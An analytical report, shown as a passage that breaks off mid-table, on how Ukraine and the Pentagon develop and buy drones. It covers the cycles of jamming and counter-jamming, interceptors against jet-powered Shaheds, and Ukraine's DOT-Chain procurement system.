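Hegseth ordered the latest changes on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* that West took leave from DIU to run the portfolio manager's office, which is to be the buying arm of the new Autonomous Warfare Command. In his memo, Hegseth asks the office to build a buying system whose product is "the ability to adapt in combat", rather than any particular drone. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

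Many of DIU's prototypes stall while searching for a buyer. The arrangement could prevent this for drones, because the command that uses them would have its own buying office. But each reorganization causes delays while people change jobs and work out who may sign what. The command is also planned to start more than four years after Hicks's speech.

The new offices will need far more money than their predecessors had. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $53.6 billion under the name "Drone Dominance". That is nearly 50 times the budget of the program that runs the Gauntlets, because the label also covers counter-drone equipment, supplying troops under attack, software and staff. Only $16.9 billion is for buying uncrewed systems. Hegseth also asked in October for roughly $50 billion through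 reconciliation, and it is unclear how far the two sums overlap. He said the department would be handling hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones within the year and millions later. Congress had approved neither request by early December.

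## Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian engineers take apart each other's captured drones to find ways to defeat them. A countermeasure that needs only a new radio setting can reach the front within days, but one that requires a new aircraft takes even Ukraine many months. In early December 2026, Ukraine still had no cheap weapon in full-scale production against the jet-powered attack drones that Russia had been launching in large numbers since July.

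### Commercial drones and jammers

Soldiers on both sides flew commercial drones during the fighting in eastern Ukraine that began in 2014, but CSIS describes private drone production in Ukraine before 2022 as tiny. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian units used commercial camera drones to find targets for artillery, and volunteers began fitting first-person-view (FPV) racing drones with explosives. Russia adopted the idea, and both armies were using FPV drones widely by the end of 2023. Neither army had to invent much because the airframes, cameras and radios were already on sale.

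Civilian radios use well-known frequencies, which makes them easy to jam, and Russia already had powerful truck-mounted jammers when the war began. Researchers at RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian jamming a major cause.

Large jammers are easier to target than small ones. Drawing on visits to Ukrainian units, Watling (2025) found in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that electronic warfare had largely moved to scattered antennas and power units, with parts that crews can replace quickly. Jamming also blocks friendly drones and radios, so even a single platoon may have to arrange the jammers on its vehicles to avoid cutting off its own communications.

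### Changing frequency

A jammer has to divide its limited power among all the frequencies it covers. Suppose a 50-watt jammer covers a band 20 megahertz wide, which gives it 2.5 watts per megahertz. If the enemy's drones start using frequencies spread over 200 megahertz, the jammer has only 0.25 watts per megahertz to cover them all. If it used to protect a vehicle out to 300 metres, it would now protect it out to about 95.

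Pilots can make this change in software if their radios can already tune to the new frequencies. Otherwise the drone and the pilot's ground station each need a new radio and usually a new antenna, because an antenna works best when its length suits the wavelength. Halving the frequency doubles the wavelength, so the new antennas may be twice as long.

The defender can respond by adding transmitters. Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy* (2025) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine built three or four lines of jamming when Russian drones got past its existing defenses. Both armies change frequencies all the time, so nobody can sensibly say which did so first.

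### Fibre-optic control

Fibre-optic drones send and receive signals through a cable instead of by radio, so radio jamming cannot block them. About half of the light carrying the signal still arrives after 10 kilometres of ordinary telecoms fibre. The airframe can stay the same, but the drone must also carry a cable reel and equipment to turn light into electrical signals. The extra weight leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives.

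Accounts differ on who fielded these drones first. Ukrainians told Hoagland, the US Army officer, that Ukraine did. But Ukrainian soldiers captured a Russian one in early 2024, and Russia was using them in large numbers in its Kursk region from that August, before Ukraine had many of its own.

The defences were mostly physical. Troops fitted vehicles with extra protection and hung nets over supply roads, which required a lot of netting but no new engineering. According to Watling, a suitably modified armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones and still be repairable.

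Both sides also attack drone pilots, who have to stay in one place while they fly and can be found even if they use fibre-optic drones. By August 2025 Russia was systematically searching for Ukrainian drone crews, partly through centralised drone units. This pushed the crews back, so their drones could not reach as far into Russian-held ground. Most FPV kills took place within three kilometres either side of Ukraine's forward positions.

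### Onboard target tracking

A drone can also withstand jamming by steering itself at the end of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. Software on the drone then looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, the drone keeps flying toward the target. Both armies were using or testing such systems by 2024, usually by adding a small computer to an existing drone.

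The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a version for drones that hunt other drones. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that this version plugs in between the thermal camera and the flight controller. The software outlines the target in green and tracks it, and the pilot still chooses how to approach.

CSIS reports that AI navigation and targeting software raised the success rate of cheap drone strikes from about 20 percent to as high as 70 percent. An increase that large would cut the number of drones needed for ten hits from 50 to about 14. The figure appears in a passage based on interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, and CSIS provides no dataset. Seventy percent was apparently the best result, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

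Some experienced pilots see no gain from automatic lock. One drone commander told Watling that his pilots would never use it while they still had a video feed, because it made them much less effective against most targets. The operators generally thought it helped against targets with a regular outline, such as antennas, air defence vehicles and other drones.

Both reports can be true, because CSIS attributes the improvement to software making up for jamming, stress and poor piloting, whereas the commander was describing skilled pilots with a working link. Tracking software would then help an army most when it has many new pilots or faces heavy jamming. The benefit probably also depends on the target, which a single success rate does not show.

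### The guided shells that stopped working

The best-known countermeasure for which figures are available is the jamming of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself using GPS. GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up and are extremely faint when they arrive, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out. A shell that loses GPS has to rely on its motion sensors, whose errors grow as it flies.

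In written testimony to Congress in March 2024, Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute said that Excalibur shells hit their targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but 6 percent of the time six weeks later.

The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the rate below 10 percent but described a decline over months. Ukraine had stopped using the shells by then. Because the two accounts differ on how fast the rate fell, the six-week figure is less certain than the 6 percent figure.

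Russia could use jammers it already had, while the United States would have had to change the guidance in shells already in storage or on their way to the front. This difference lets the jamming side act much faster. Watling found that Ukrainian forces value laser-guided shells for well-protected targets partly because radio jamming does not affect them. However, someone has to point a laser at the target, and if a drone does it, the enemy can attack the drone.

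### What the published cycle lengths measure

| Interval | Who gave it | What was changing |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to three months | Samuel Bendett, quoted by CEPA | New drones and new defences on both sides |
| A few weeks | Rachael Hoagland | The exchange of jamming and counter-jamming |
| Six weeks | Dan Patt, March 2024 | Russian jamming, until it defeated one type of shell |
| Two to three months | Zelensky, September 2025 | Russia's attack drones |
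| Three to four times a year | Rachael Hoagland | One manufacturer's hardware and software |

Patt's figure is a response delay, and the others are different kinds of adaptation cycles. Zelensky, for instance, was counting only one side's moves. Because these numbers measure different things, their average would not describe anyone's experience.

Estimates of how long adaptation takes probably differ more because of the size of the change than because of the source. Zelensky's figure of two to three months is plausible for a new camera or a better antenna on an existing attack drone. A new engine and airframe took Russia well over a year. Ukrainian military intelligence warned in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production of a jet-powered attack drone, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, but Russia did not launch jet-powered drones in large numbers until the summer of 2026.

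### How Ukraine learned to stop Shaheds

The Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that flies to a programmed target and explodes. Russia began importing it from Iran in 2022, named it the Geran-2, and soon built its own at a factory in Tatarstan. Russia could launch so many that Ukraine could not afford to fire a missile at each one, but the drone flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, slow enough for a machine gun crew to hit.

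Ukraine relied at first on jamming and on mobile teams with guns. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that Russian drone launches rose from about 400 a month in mid-2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026. Mobile teams alone could not keep up with this increase. In June 2025, Zelensky credited mobile teams with about a third of the Shaheds shot down and announced that Ukraine had also begun using interceptor drones (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Is Already Using Interceptors to Shoot Down Shahed Drones*, 2025).

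A pilot either rams the interceptor into the Shahed or detonates it alongside. Zelensky said in October 2025 that an interceptor cost $3,500 to $5,000 and a Shahed more than $100,000, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy reveals cost and efficiency rate of interceptor drones* (2025). Even if Ukraine used three interceptors on one Shahed, it would spend at most $15,000. The Sting, a widely used model from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, cost about $2,300 by August 2026.

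Ukraine's production of interceptors grew quickly. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 20 companies built 100,000 interceptors in a year, and that interceptors succeeded in more than 60 percent of missions. Interceptors' share of the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down doubled over four months in 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*.

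Officials also announced that interceptors had destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026. Most of these must have been smaller types, such as the scouting drones that fly over the front, because Russia launched fewer than 7,500 Shaheds and other long-range drones even in its record month.

By about May 2026, Ukraine was stopping around 95 percent of the propeller-driven drones. Wild Hornets estimates that Ukraine took about a year to go from its first effective interceptors to destroying the great majority of Shaheds. Producing the first working model took a small part of that year. Ukraine also had to build tens of thousands of interceptors, train crews, and give them radars and control systems.

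In the meantime, Russia modified its existing Shahed drones. It added rear-facing cameras so that operators could see an interceptor coming, air-to-air missiles to threaten Ukrainian helicopters, and then jammers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Ukraine's interception rate still rose.

### Why jets defeat the interceptors

Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 have jet engines and fly at up to about 650 kilometres an hour. If radar detects a propeller-driven Shahed 50 kilometres away, the defenders have about 16 minutes before it arrives, compared with five minutes for a jet flying at 600 kilometres an hour.

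The jet's speed also leaves the pilot less time to line up the hit. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour gains on an ordinary Shahed from behind at about 32 metres a second, so if its camera picks up the Shahed at 500 metres, the pilot has nearly 16 seconds. Even a new interceptor that can reach 450 kilometres an hour cannot catch the jet from behind. It has to meet the jet nearly head-on, and the two close the same 500 metres in under two seconds.

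Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, explained in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that a faster interceptor is not enough, because guidance, tracking and the final turn onto the target all run into technical limits at these speeds. Air defence missiles can handle such speeds, since they already shoot down cruise missiles. But a missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Ukraine had built cheap interceptors to avoid using missiles on drones.

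Jet-powered drones have drawbacks for Russia too. Their small engines are expensive and burn a lot of fuel, and their airframes have to be stronger. Kolesnyk thinks they work best at ranges of 200 to 600 kilometres, so Russia still has a use for the older model.

Ukraine recorded only about 180 jet drones in 2025. Colonel Yurii Ihnat of the Air Force told Rushton that Russia launched five times as many in July 2026 as in June. By August, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was building about 3,000 a month.

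| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share shot down |
|---|---|---|
| June | About 350 | Not published |
| July | About 1,500 | Not published |
| August, to the 30th | More than 2,500 | Not published |
| September | 2,730 to 3,500 | 55 to 57 percent |
| October | Not published | About two-thirds |
| One week in late November | About 1,100 | 77 percent |
| Early December | Not published | About 80 percent |

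The September counts differ partly because Zelensky gave the lower one before the month was over, while the higher one, from Air Force Command, covers the whole month. The late November total is calculated from the 255 jets that Ukraine failed to shoot down that week, a count given in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

### Ukraine's response up to December 2026

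Jet-powered Shaheds did not take Ukraine completely by surprise. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Downs Jet-Powered Shahed for the First Time* reported that Sting interceptors shot down several on 30 November 2025. The shootdowns showed that a skilled pilot could do it in the right conditions. Wild Hornets began work on a dedicated interceptor early in 2026. That April, Zelensky said mass production of interceptors that could destroy jet-powered drones was a matter of time, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy says mass production of interceptors capable of destroying jet-powered drones* (2026).

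Developing the Sting S took longer than that suggested. A Wild Hornets representative said in NV's *Wild Hornets' Sting S hits jet-powered Gerans* (2026) that improving the existing Sting would not have been enough, so the company had to create a new product. Its engineers were also busy countering propeller-driven Shaheds, because before the summer Russia sometimes launched more than 1,000 of them in a day. To counter these, they developed a system that lets experienced pilots remotely control interceptors in different parts of the country. The system also proved useful against jet-powered drones, and most of the Sting S's early kills relied on it.

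By late August Ukraine had field-tested four models of fast interceptor. In early October it was testing five, and expected to have about 400 of one model by the end of the month. The Sting S had destroyed about ten jet-powered drones. By 4 December Wild Hornets had finished the first stage of combat tests and was starting limited production, with the first batches going to units for larger trials, according to РБК-Україна's *В Україні запустили виробництво високошвидкісного перехоплювача реактивних "Шахедів"* (2026).

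The share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down rose much faster than its supply of new interceptors. On 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put that share at 80 percent or more (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cautions that officials may have measured this figure and September's 55 percent differently. Still, the October and November results suggest a real and fairly steady rise.

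The new interceptors probably explain little of it. If Ukraine had received all 400 in October and 60 percent had hit, they would have destroyed 240 jets at a time when Russia was launching thousands a month. Drapatyi said American-made F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jets shot down. That is about 32 of every 100 launched. Katola (2026) reports in *From laser to F-16 cannon* that Ukraine also showed off kills by a laser and a ground robot in November, but that a presidential adviser thought it too early to discuss serial production of the laser.

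Ukraine therefore filled the gap mostly with weapons it already had. This was much quicker than waiting for a new weapon, but it is hard to sustain. Drapatyi acknowledged problems with the supply of air-to-air missiles for the F-16s and Ukraine's Soviet-designed MiGs. In November Zelensky warned that maintenance and repairs were limiting the F-16s' time in the air. Using fighters against drones also leaves them less time for other missions.

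Ukraine is intercepting a larger share of drones, but the number getting through has not fallen to a similar degree. In September, roughly 300 jet drones a week got through. In late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent, but 255 still got through because Russia was launching many more. If Ukraine had stopped 95 percent of the drones launched in May, about 85 a week would have got through. Drapatyi called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation".

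How long this response has taken depends on the starting date. By December 2026, 22 months had passed since Ukraine's intelligence service described the threat, Wild Hornets had been working on its interceptor for most of a year, and the mass launches had been going on for five months. A cheap countermeasure was still not available in large numbers.

### Was money the limit?

In September 2026 Zelensky blamed a lack of money. Zoria (2026), in *Money, not engineering, is what stands between Ukraine and Russia's fastest drones*, wrote that dozens of companies were working on the problem, but nobody had paid for production on the scale Ukraine needed.

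Zelensky had given different explanations before. In October 2025, when the threat was still the ordinary Shahed, he called money "a real problem" for companies trying to expand production. *Ukraine lacks interceptor drones* quotes him as saying by that December that the issue was no longer money and that manufacturers could not build interceptors quickly enough. UNN's version, *Manufacturers cannot produce as much as is currently needed*, includes his qualification "or not only about money".

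The engineering of interceptors for jet-powered Shaheds was unfinished when he made the claim. Eight days earlier, his own office had announced that prototypes existed but still needed work to be effective enough, according to President of Ukraine's *Production of Interceptors for Jet-Powered "Shaheds" Must Be Accelerated* (2026). Three weeks after the claim, four of the five models were due to remain in testing. A bigger budget in September could have paid for more interceptors, but the designs might not have worked.

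Parts were also scarce. In October, Zelensky called engines "key" and admitted that Ukraine imported many of them and did not make enough itself, NV reported in *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model by end of October* (2026). Money can buy engines if suppliers have them, but building a new engine factory takes time. According to Mukhina's *"We need asymmetric effect," Defense Minister Khmara says* (2026), Ukraine planned to offer grants for turbojets only after contests for air-to-air missiles and radars, which opened at the end of October.

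The best evidence for Zelensky's view concerns producing interceptors once a design works. NV reported in *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, thought Ukraine could design suitable interceptors and that the main obstacle was building them cheaply in large numbers. Early funding was also modest. One EU-backed scheme for fast interceptors supported 12 technologies with up to €150,000 each, or €1.8 million at most. By contrast, Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that, according to documents Zelensky described, Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and similar weapons.

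By September 2026, more money could no longer shorten the engineering quickly. A year earlier, it might well have done so by letting companies test more designs at once and stock up on engines. Zelensky's claim fits the ordinary interceptors of October 2025 fairly well, and it may fit the jet interceptors once they pass their tests. Between those two stages, Ukraine had to wait for engineers and engine suppliers, even though it was willing to buy quickly.

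## How Ukraine approves, buys and delivers drones

Ukraine still takes roughly six months to two and a half years to get a new weapon from a stated need to delivery in quantity. The timeline of weeks that admirers of the Ukrainian system often cite applies to official approvals, changes to drones already in use, and orders for drones that a manufacturer has in stock.

### How long each stage takes

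CSIS compared the stages of Ukrainian acquisition before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The bottom row of the table shows the total if each stage starts when the previous one ends.

| Stage | Before the invasion | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | 3 to 6 months | A few weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
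| Testing and approval | 1 to 2 years | About 2 weeks for most drones and jammers, up to 3 months for other equipment |
| Contracting | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |
| Total | About 7 to 28 years | About 6 months to 2.5 years |

In the totals, "a few weeks" means three weeks and "a few months" means three months. Few products would be slowest at every stage, and a company can save time by ordering parts before it has a contract. The CSIS report on American drones gives averages of about 11 years before the invasion and 18 months since, or as little as six months for small expendable systems. Those averages fit the table well.

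Part of the improvement comes from a change in what Ukraine buys. The old figures mostly describe state-owned design bureaus, which worked on missiles and other complicated weapons. The new prototype figure comes from private companies, many of which build small drones from commercial parts. The Palyanitsa missile took three times as long as the longest prototyping time in the table.

The old system also often produced nothing. In 2021 the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said Ukraine had met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment since 2014. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had been running for at least 20 years.

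Contracting and production now take about two-thirds of the total time. Approval takes a drone maker about two weeks, so abolishing it would barely shorten the wait for a new product.

A change to an existing drone can skip most of the stages, because the maker already has a contract and a production line. RUSI researchers cited by CSIS found that an FPV drone could go from a need at the front to mass production in two months. Software is faster, and government sources told CSIS that entirely new software capabilities had appeared within weeks.

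### Approval for wartime use

Before the invasion, a new weapon had to pass factory tests and state trials before a military commission would consider it. It then needed a catalogue number and separate approval for operation before the military could buy it in quantity. FPV drones had no name in the military's catalogue, so officials could not buy them through normal channels even when soldiers were using them.

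The government now requires only the last step, approval for operation, which allows limited use in combat. The manufacturer submits five documents covering the product's purpose, design, specifications and test results. If they are in order, a Defence Ministry commission issues the approval and a NATO catalogue number. In 2024 the ministry halved its official time limit from 20 days to 10, although some approvals still take three months.

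Drones and electronic warfare equipment go through a shorter approval process. The General Staff's directorate for unmanned systems both tests and approves them. Soldiers with combat experience sit on the evaluation commissions and have a decisive say. The tests include real jamming. A company without its own test range can apply online to use a state one.

The simplified approval is valid only in wartime. Officials expect every system to go through full adoption once the fighting stops, a process that used to take one to two years. By November 2026 the government's online weapons store listed more than 1,800 items. Unless Ukraine changes the rules first, peace could create a very long queue for adoption and leave the army unable to reorder drones it had relied on for years.

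### Money that units can spend

In 2023 Ukraine set up a separate budget for drones, with faster purchasing rules than those for tanks and artillery. It started at 30 billion hryvnias (about $800 million). By 2025 the money for drones and similar commercial technology had reached about 165 billion hryvnias ($4 billion), nearly a third of all spending on weapons and military equipment. The cabinet can add money without waiting for the next annual budget, as it did with 8 billion hryvnias in February 2025.

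Some of this money goes straight to combat units. Nearly 700 of them can buy drones, jammers, sensors and other small equipment directly from companies, using a list that the unit's commander approves. In December 2024 the government set aside 27 billion hryvnias ($650 million) for units to spend on drones over the next 11 months. Local councils also gave units 16 billion hryvnias in 2023.

A Ukrainian unit with money in its account can therefore start buying an approved drone almost at once, while the American brigade with the jammed radios waited 25 months for Congress to fund a new program.

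Ukraine leaves most early research to private companies. No government grant exceeds 8 million hryvnias (less than $200,000). A company normally builds a working prototype with its own money and recovers the cost only if the military buys the product. This saves public money, but it also makes development look quicker than it is, because the official timeline leaves out the months of unpaid work and many failed designs that come before the military's first test.

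### Soldiers, engineers and reward points

Ukrainian units often tell engineers about a problem through personal contacts instead of sending a formal requirement to the General Staff. Some engineers work close to the front and change their products there. Drones can officially remain prototypes for a long time because their makers upgrade them as often as once a month.

Brave1, a government technology cluster led by the Ministry of Digital Transformation, tries to help new companies that lack personal contacts with soldiers. It runs hackathons and publishes challenges based on problems from the front. Its online catalogue, Brave1 Market, mostly displays products from small companies, according to DSEI, a British defence exhibition.

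Units can exchange reward points for drones and other equipment, including some of these products. Under a program called Army of Drones Bonus, they earn points for destroying targets or completing missions, and officials check strikes against video. The most successful crews get more supplies without persuading a headquarters that they need them, and the videos give officials evidence about which weapons work.

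Under the points scheme, a unit facing unusually heavy jamming may hit fewer targets and earn fewer points, even though it needs new equipment most. Crews may also be tempted to choose targets worth more points over targets that matter more to the battle.

A newer scheme should make drone supplies less dependent on points. In June 2026 the Defence Ministry began testing "Basic Level", which guarantees combat units a monthly supply of drones, according to the *DOT June Procurement Report* (2026) by StateWatch, a Ukrainian watchdog for public purchasing. The amount depends on where a unit is and how heavy the fighting is there, and the commander-in-chief keeps a reserve for emergencies.

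### One order through DOT-Chain Defence

DOT-Chain Defence is the government's online weapons store, run by the Defence Procurement Agency. It opened in July 2025 as a trial for 12 brigades, and more than 500 combat units now use it. Janes (2026) reported that on 1 January 2026 Ukraine merged the agency with the one that buys food, clothing and other non-lethal supplies. The paperwork thus became more centralized even as units gained more freedom to choose their weapons.

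Suppose the brigade with the jammed radios were Ukrainian. It has money from the Defence Ministry to spend in the store, and it may have points as well. An officer logs in and looks for an FPV drone whose radio uses a frequency the enemy isn't jamming. Since June 2026, officers have also been able to configure some drones by choosing from the manufacturer's modifications when they order.

The agency, rather than the brigade, signs the contract with the manufacturer, arranges transport and pays the bill, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026). The officer doesn't need to file a paper request or get a series of approvals from higher headquarters.

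The agency said in October that items in stock ship to troops an average of eight days after they are ordered, as reported in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Кожен п’ятий безпілотник постачається через DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). A product that the manufacturer still has to build takes about six weeks. Because the eight-day figure only runs to shipment, the brigade may wait a little longer for the drones to arrive.

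If the enemy changes its jamming every two months and the brigade orders on the first day, a drone from a manufacturer's stock could be useful for about seven weeks, but one built to order for only about two. The agency has not said what share of orders it fills from stock.

In late 2025, when 180 units had access to the store, in-stock items took an average of ten days to arrive, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *MoD allocates additional UAH 1.9 billion for drone procurements via DOT-Chain Defence*. Nearly three times as many units now use the store, and the average is two days shorter.

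By November 2026 units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items through the store, the ministry said in a statement carried by Компьютерное Обозрение's *Через систему DOT-Chain Defence військовим поставили понад 1,5 млн дронів* (2026). They were worth more than 100 billion hryvnias. Mukhina put the total value at over $2 billion in a November article for Euromaidan Press. FPV drones, interceptors, bombers and fixed-wing drones made up most of the total.

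The crews of the Drone Line, a presidential project to expand the most effective drone units, first used the store to spend reward points, then asked to spend part of their regular funding there. The ministry gave them 2.1 billion hryvnias in April 2026, and they placed orders worth 185 million within two weeks, according to StateWatch's *DOT April Procurement Report* (2026).

The eight-day figure describes a minority of Ukraine's drone supply. Since the store opened, it has supplied one in five of the drones that the agency has bought. The rest came through tenders or direct contracts, and officials describe the store as a supplement to this central buying. The store's share by value is probably smaller. In the first half of 2026, the agency signed drone contracts worth about $7.5 billion, more than three times the value of what the store had delivered in 16 months, although contracts and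 deliveries are different measures.

### Too many models and too little scrutiny

Letting units choose produces a very mixed arsenal. In its first four months, the store offered more than 180 FPV models from 40 manufacturers, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *First 100,000 FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian military through the DOT-Chain Defence*. Models can differ in batteries, radios and ground stations, so a crew that runs out of drones may be unable to use a neighbouring brigade's. Repair workshops also need more kinds of spare parts.

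Variety also has a military benefit, because an enemy who learns to jam one model may not be able to jam another. If every Ukrainian FPV drone used the same radio, a single new type of jammer could ground them all. Standard batteries and connectors would remove some of the inconvenience of using many models and keep that protection.

Corruption is a more serious worry, given Ukraine's record. Before the invasion, about 95 percent of state defence purchases were secret, and suppliers without connections often learned of a contract only after someone else had won it. Most weapons purchases still go through negotiation, which is faster than an open auction but harder for outsiders to check. In June 2026 the agency also began hiding the models and quantities in its public drone tenders. StateWatch objected that outsiders could no longer compare the prices with market prices.

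The officer who picks a drone in the online store does not handle the payment, which is a useful safeguard. A manufacturer could still bribe an officer to pick its drone, but the electronic record would show who ordered what. Direct purchases by nearly 700 units are harder to audit.

The ministry has begun moving large orders to competitive tenders. The first, in June 2026, covered tens of thousands of heavy bomber and medium-range strike drones. The agency planned to choose two to four suppliers of each type, with no company getting more than half of the order. A similar method had cut the price of artillery shells by more than 16 percent.

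A tender for fibre-optic drones soon caused a public dispute. The manufacturer General Cherry said the specifications suited only a few companies, perhaps just one, and prepared a complaint to Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, replied that the company could disrupt the purchase of hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Dispute flares around drone tender*. In September the agency was going ahead with the tender anyway, LB.ua's *Скандал навколо тендера на оптоволоконні дрони* (2026) reported.

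Tenders also give units less choice. According to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026), an interview with Volodymyr Chuhai, the head of the store project, the new tenders are decided mainly on the lowest price. In the store, manufacturers also compete on service and speed of delivery. Choosing by price makes sense for identical shells, but drones differ, and the cheapest may have a radio that the enemy already knows how to jam.

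### Chinese fibre, quality and makers' cash

About 60 percent of the world's optical fibre comes from China. According to StateWatch, the price there rose from $2.33 a kilometre in January 2025 to about $30 by the end of March 2026. Builders of AI data centres and both armies wanted more fibre, and Chinese producers gave Russian buyers priority for exports. Some Ukrainian companies switched to European or American fibre at up to $50 a kilometre. At that price, a 10-kilometre reel costs $500, compared with $70 for the Chinese fibre they had used before. The price of a fibre-optic drone on Brave1 Market roughly doubled.

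The shortage made the drones more expensive but did not stop deliveries. dev.ua (2026) reported that the army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and that by April 2026 it had already received more than 92 percent of that number that year.

Ukraine also buys complete Chinese drones. In April 2026 alone, the agency ordered 15,525 reconnaissance drones made by DJI and Autel. American law would bar the Pentagon from most such purchases. Ukraine accepts the risk of buying from China because it needs the drones now, but China could hurt it badly by stopping sales.

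There is less evidence on quality. Military inspectors seldom supervise production at private factories, so the army relies on manufacturers' guarantees and its own checks at delivery. Approval covers a model, not each batch, so a later batch with cheaper motors might perform worse. In April the agency cancelled contracts for 451 of the Chinese reconnaissance drones, probably because they did not meet its quality requirements. Units can punish a manufacturer for faulty drones by ordering from another, but only after discovering the fault, possibly in combat.

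Manufacturers complain that they are paid late and unpredictably. Until April 2026, the store paid only after delivery. A company that took six weeks to build an order had to pay for all the parts itself, and a small firm might have to finish one order before it could afford to start the next. Reliable manufacturers can now get part of the payment in advance. Central contracts already allowed advances of up to 70 percent, but many had fixed prices, and the rise in fibre costs made some of them unprofitable within weeks. Since late March, the agency has been able to adjust the price when components become more expensive.

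Basic Level should also help, because it promises manufacturers six to twelve months of predictable demand, which is long enough to justify buying machines and hiring workers. But that is several times longer than a typical round of jamming and counter-jamming, so the ministry guarantees the number of drones and lets units pick the models through the store. A unit that can't get the model it wants will receive one with similar specifications, which may not help if only the model it wanted could get through the jamming.

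### What a country at peace could copy

CSIS argues that the United States should adopt much of the Ukrainian approach, starting with small drones. It proposes a much longer list of approved models and a separate drone budget that could pay for development, purchase and upkeep. The military commands that run American operations in each region, which now control about 0.7 percent of the defence budget, would get money to buy from the list themselves. Fighter jets and submarines would stay in the existing system, as Ukraine's conventional weapons stayed in its older one.

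Some American offices have already done parts of this without a war. The Navy's office for digital services told CSIS that an online ticketing system had cut its average time for setting requirements from three years to three months. After the office's open call to companies in 2022, one AI analytics firm went from a proposal to a fielding contract in seven months. But software needs no factory, so these examples are weak evidence of how fast the Navy could obtain thousands of drones.

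NATO, France and the United States have announced platforms similar to the Ukrainian store, according to a Ukrainian ministry statement relayed by InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026). Britain also has a defence marketplace. The website is easier to copy than the practice of giving units their own money to spend. An American brigade with an online catalogue but no money of its own would still have to wait for the budget.

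Sceptics can point out that much of the system depends on the invasion. Ukrainian companies risk their own money on prototypes because the army uses up drones constantly and has to keep buying. A peacetime army uses some drones for training and stores the rest, so a company may spend a year on a good design and find no customer. Ukraine's factories are also in the same country as the front, while shipping alone could take longer than eight days for American troops in the western Pacific.

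War also makes more risk acceptable. A Ukrainian unit that turns down a lightly tested drone may have no drone. In peacetime a unit can usually wait, and an accident in training is much harder to justify. Ukraine limited the simplified approval to wartime, which suggests that its officials see the risk this way too.

War alone did not speed up Ukraine's acquisition system. The country had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014 and had created a ministry to modernize its arms industry in 2020, yet acquisition still took an average of 11 years. The government changed the rules only when the country's survival was at stake, which suggests that political will is harder to copy than any particular rule. But many of the changes were ordinary administrative ones that any defence ministry could make, such as halving a deadline for approvals, putting experienced drone pilots on test commissions or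 letting a commander spend a small budget on items from an approved list.

Constant combat feedback is the part of Ukraine's system that a peacetime army would find hardest to replace. The army could pay engineers to study its drones and jam them, give the manufacturers a few weeks to respond, and then repeat the exercise. This would test whether its buyers and suppliers could keep up, but troops would still have to find out which frequencies the enemy jams in the first weeks of a war.

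## What a slow response costs, and when scale matters more than speed

A countermeasure protects troops from the day they receive it until the enemy finds a way around it. If the enemy keeps changing, a slow defender can pay for one countermeasure after another and get little use out of any of them.

A simple model illustrates the cost of delay. Suppose an enemy changes its jamming every A weeks, and D weeks after each change every unit receives a countermeasure that completely defeats the new version. The troops then have protection for this share of the time:

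share of time protected = max(0, 1 − D/A)

The "max" sets the share to zero when the countermeasure arrives after the enemy's next change. The table assumes the enemy changes its jamming every eight weeks. In the last column, each countermeasure works against four successive versions of the jamming, so the defender needs a new one only every 32 weeks.

| Response delay | Countermeasure works against one version | Countermeasure works against four versions |
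|---|---|---|
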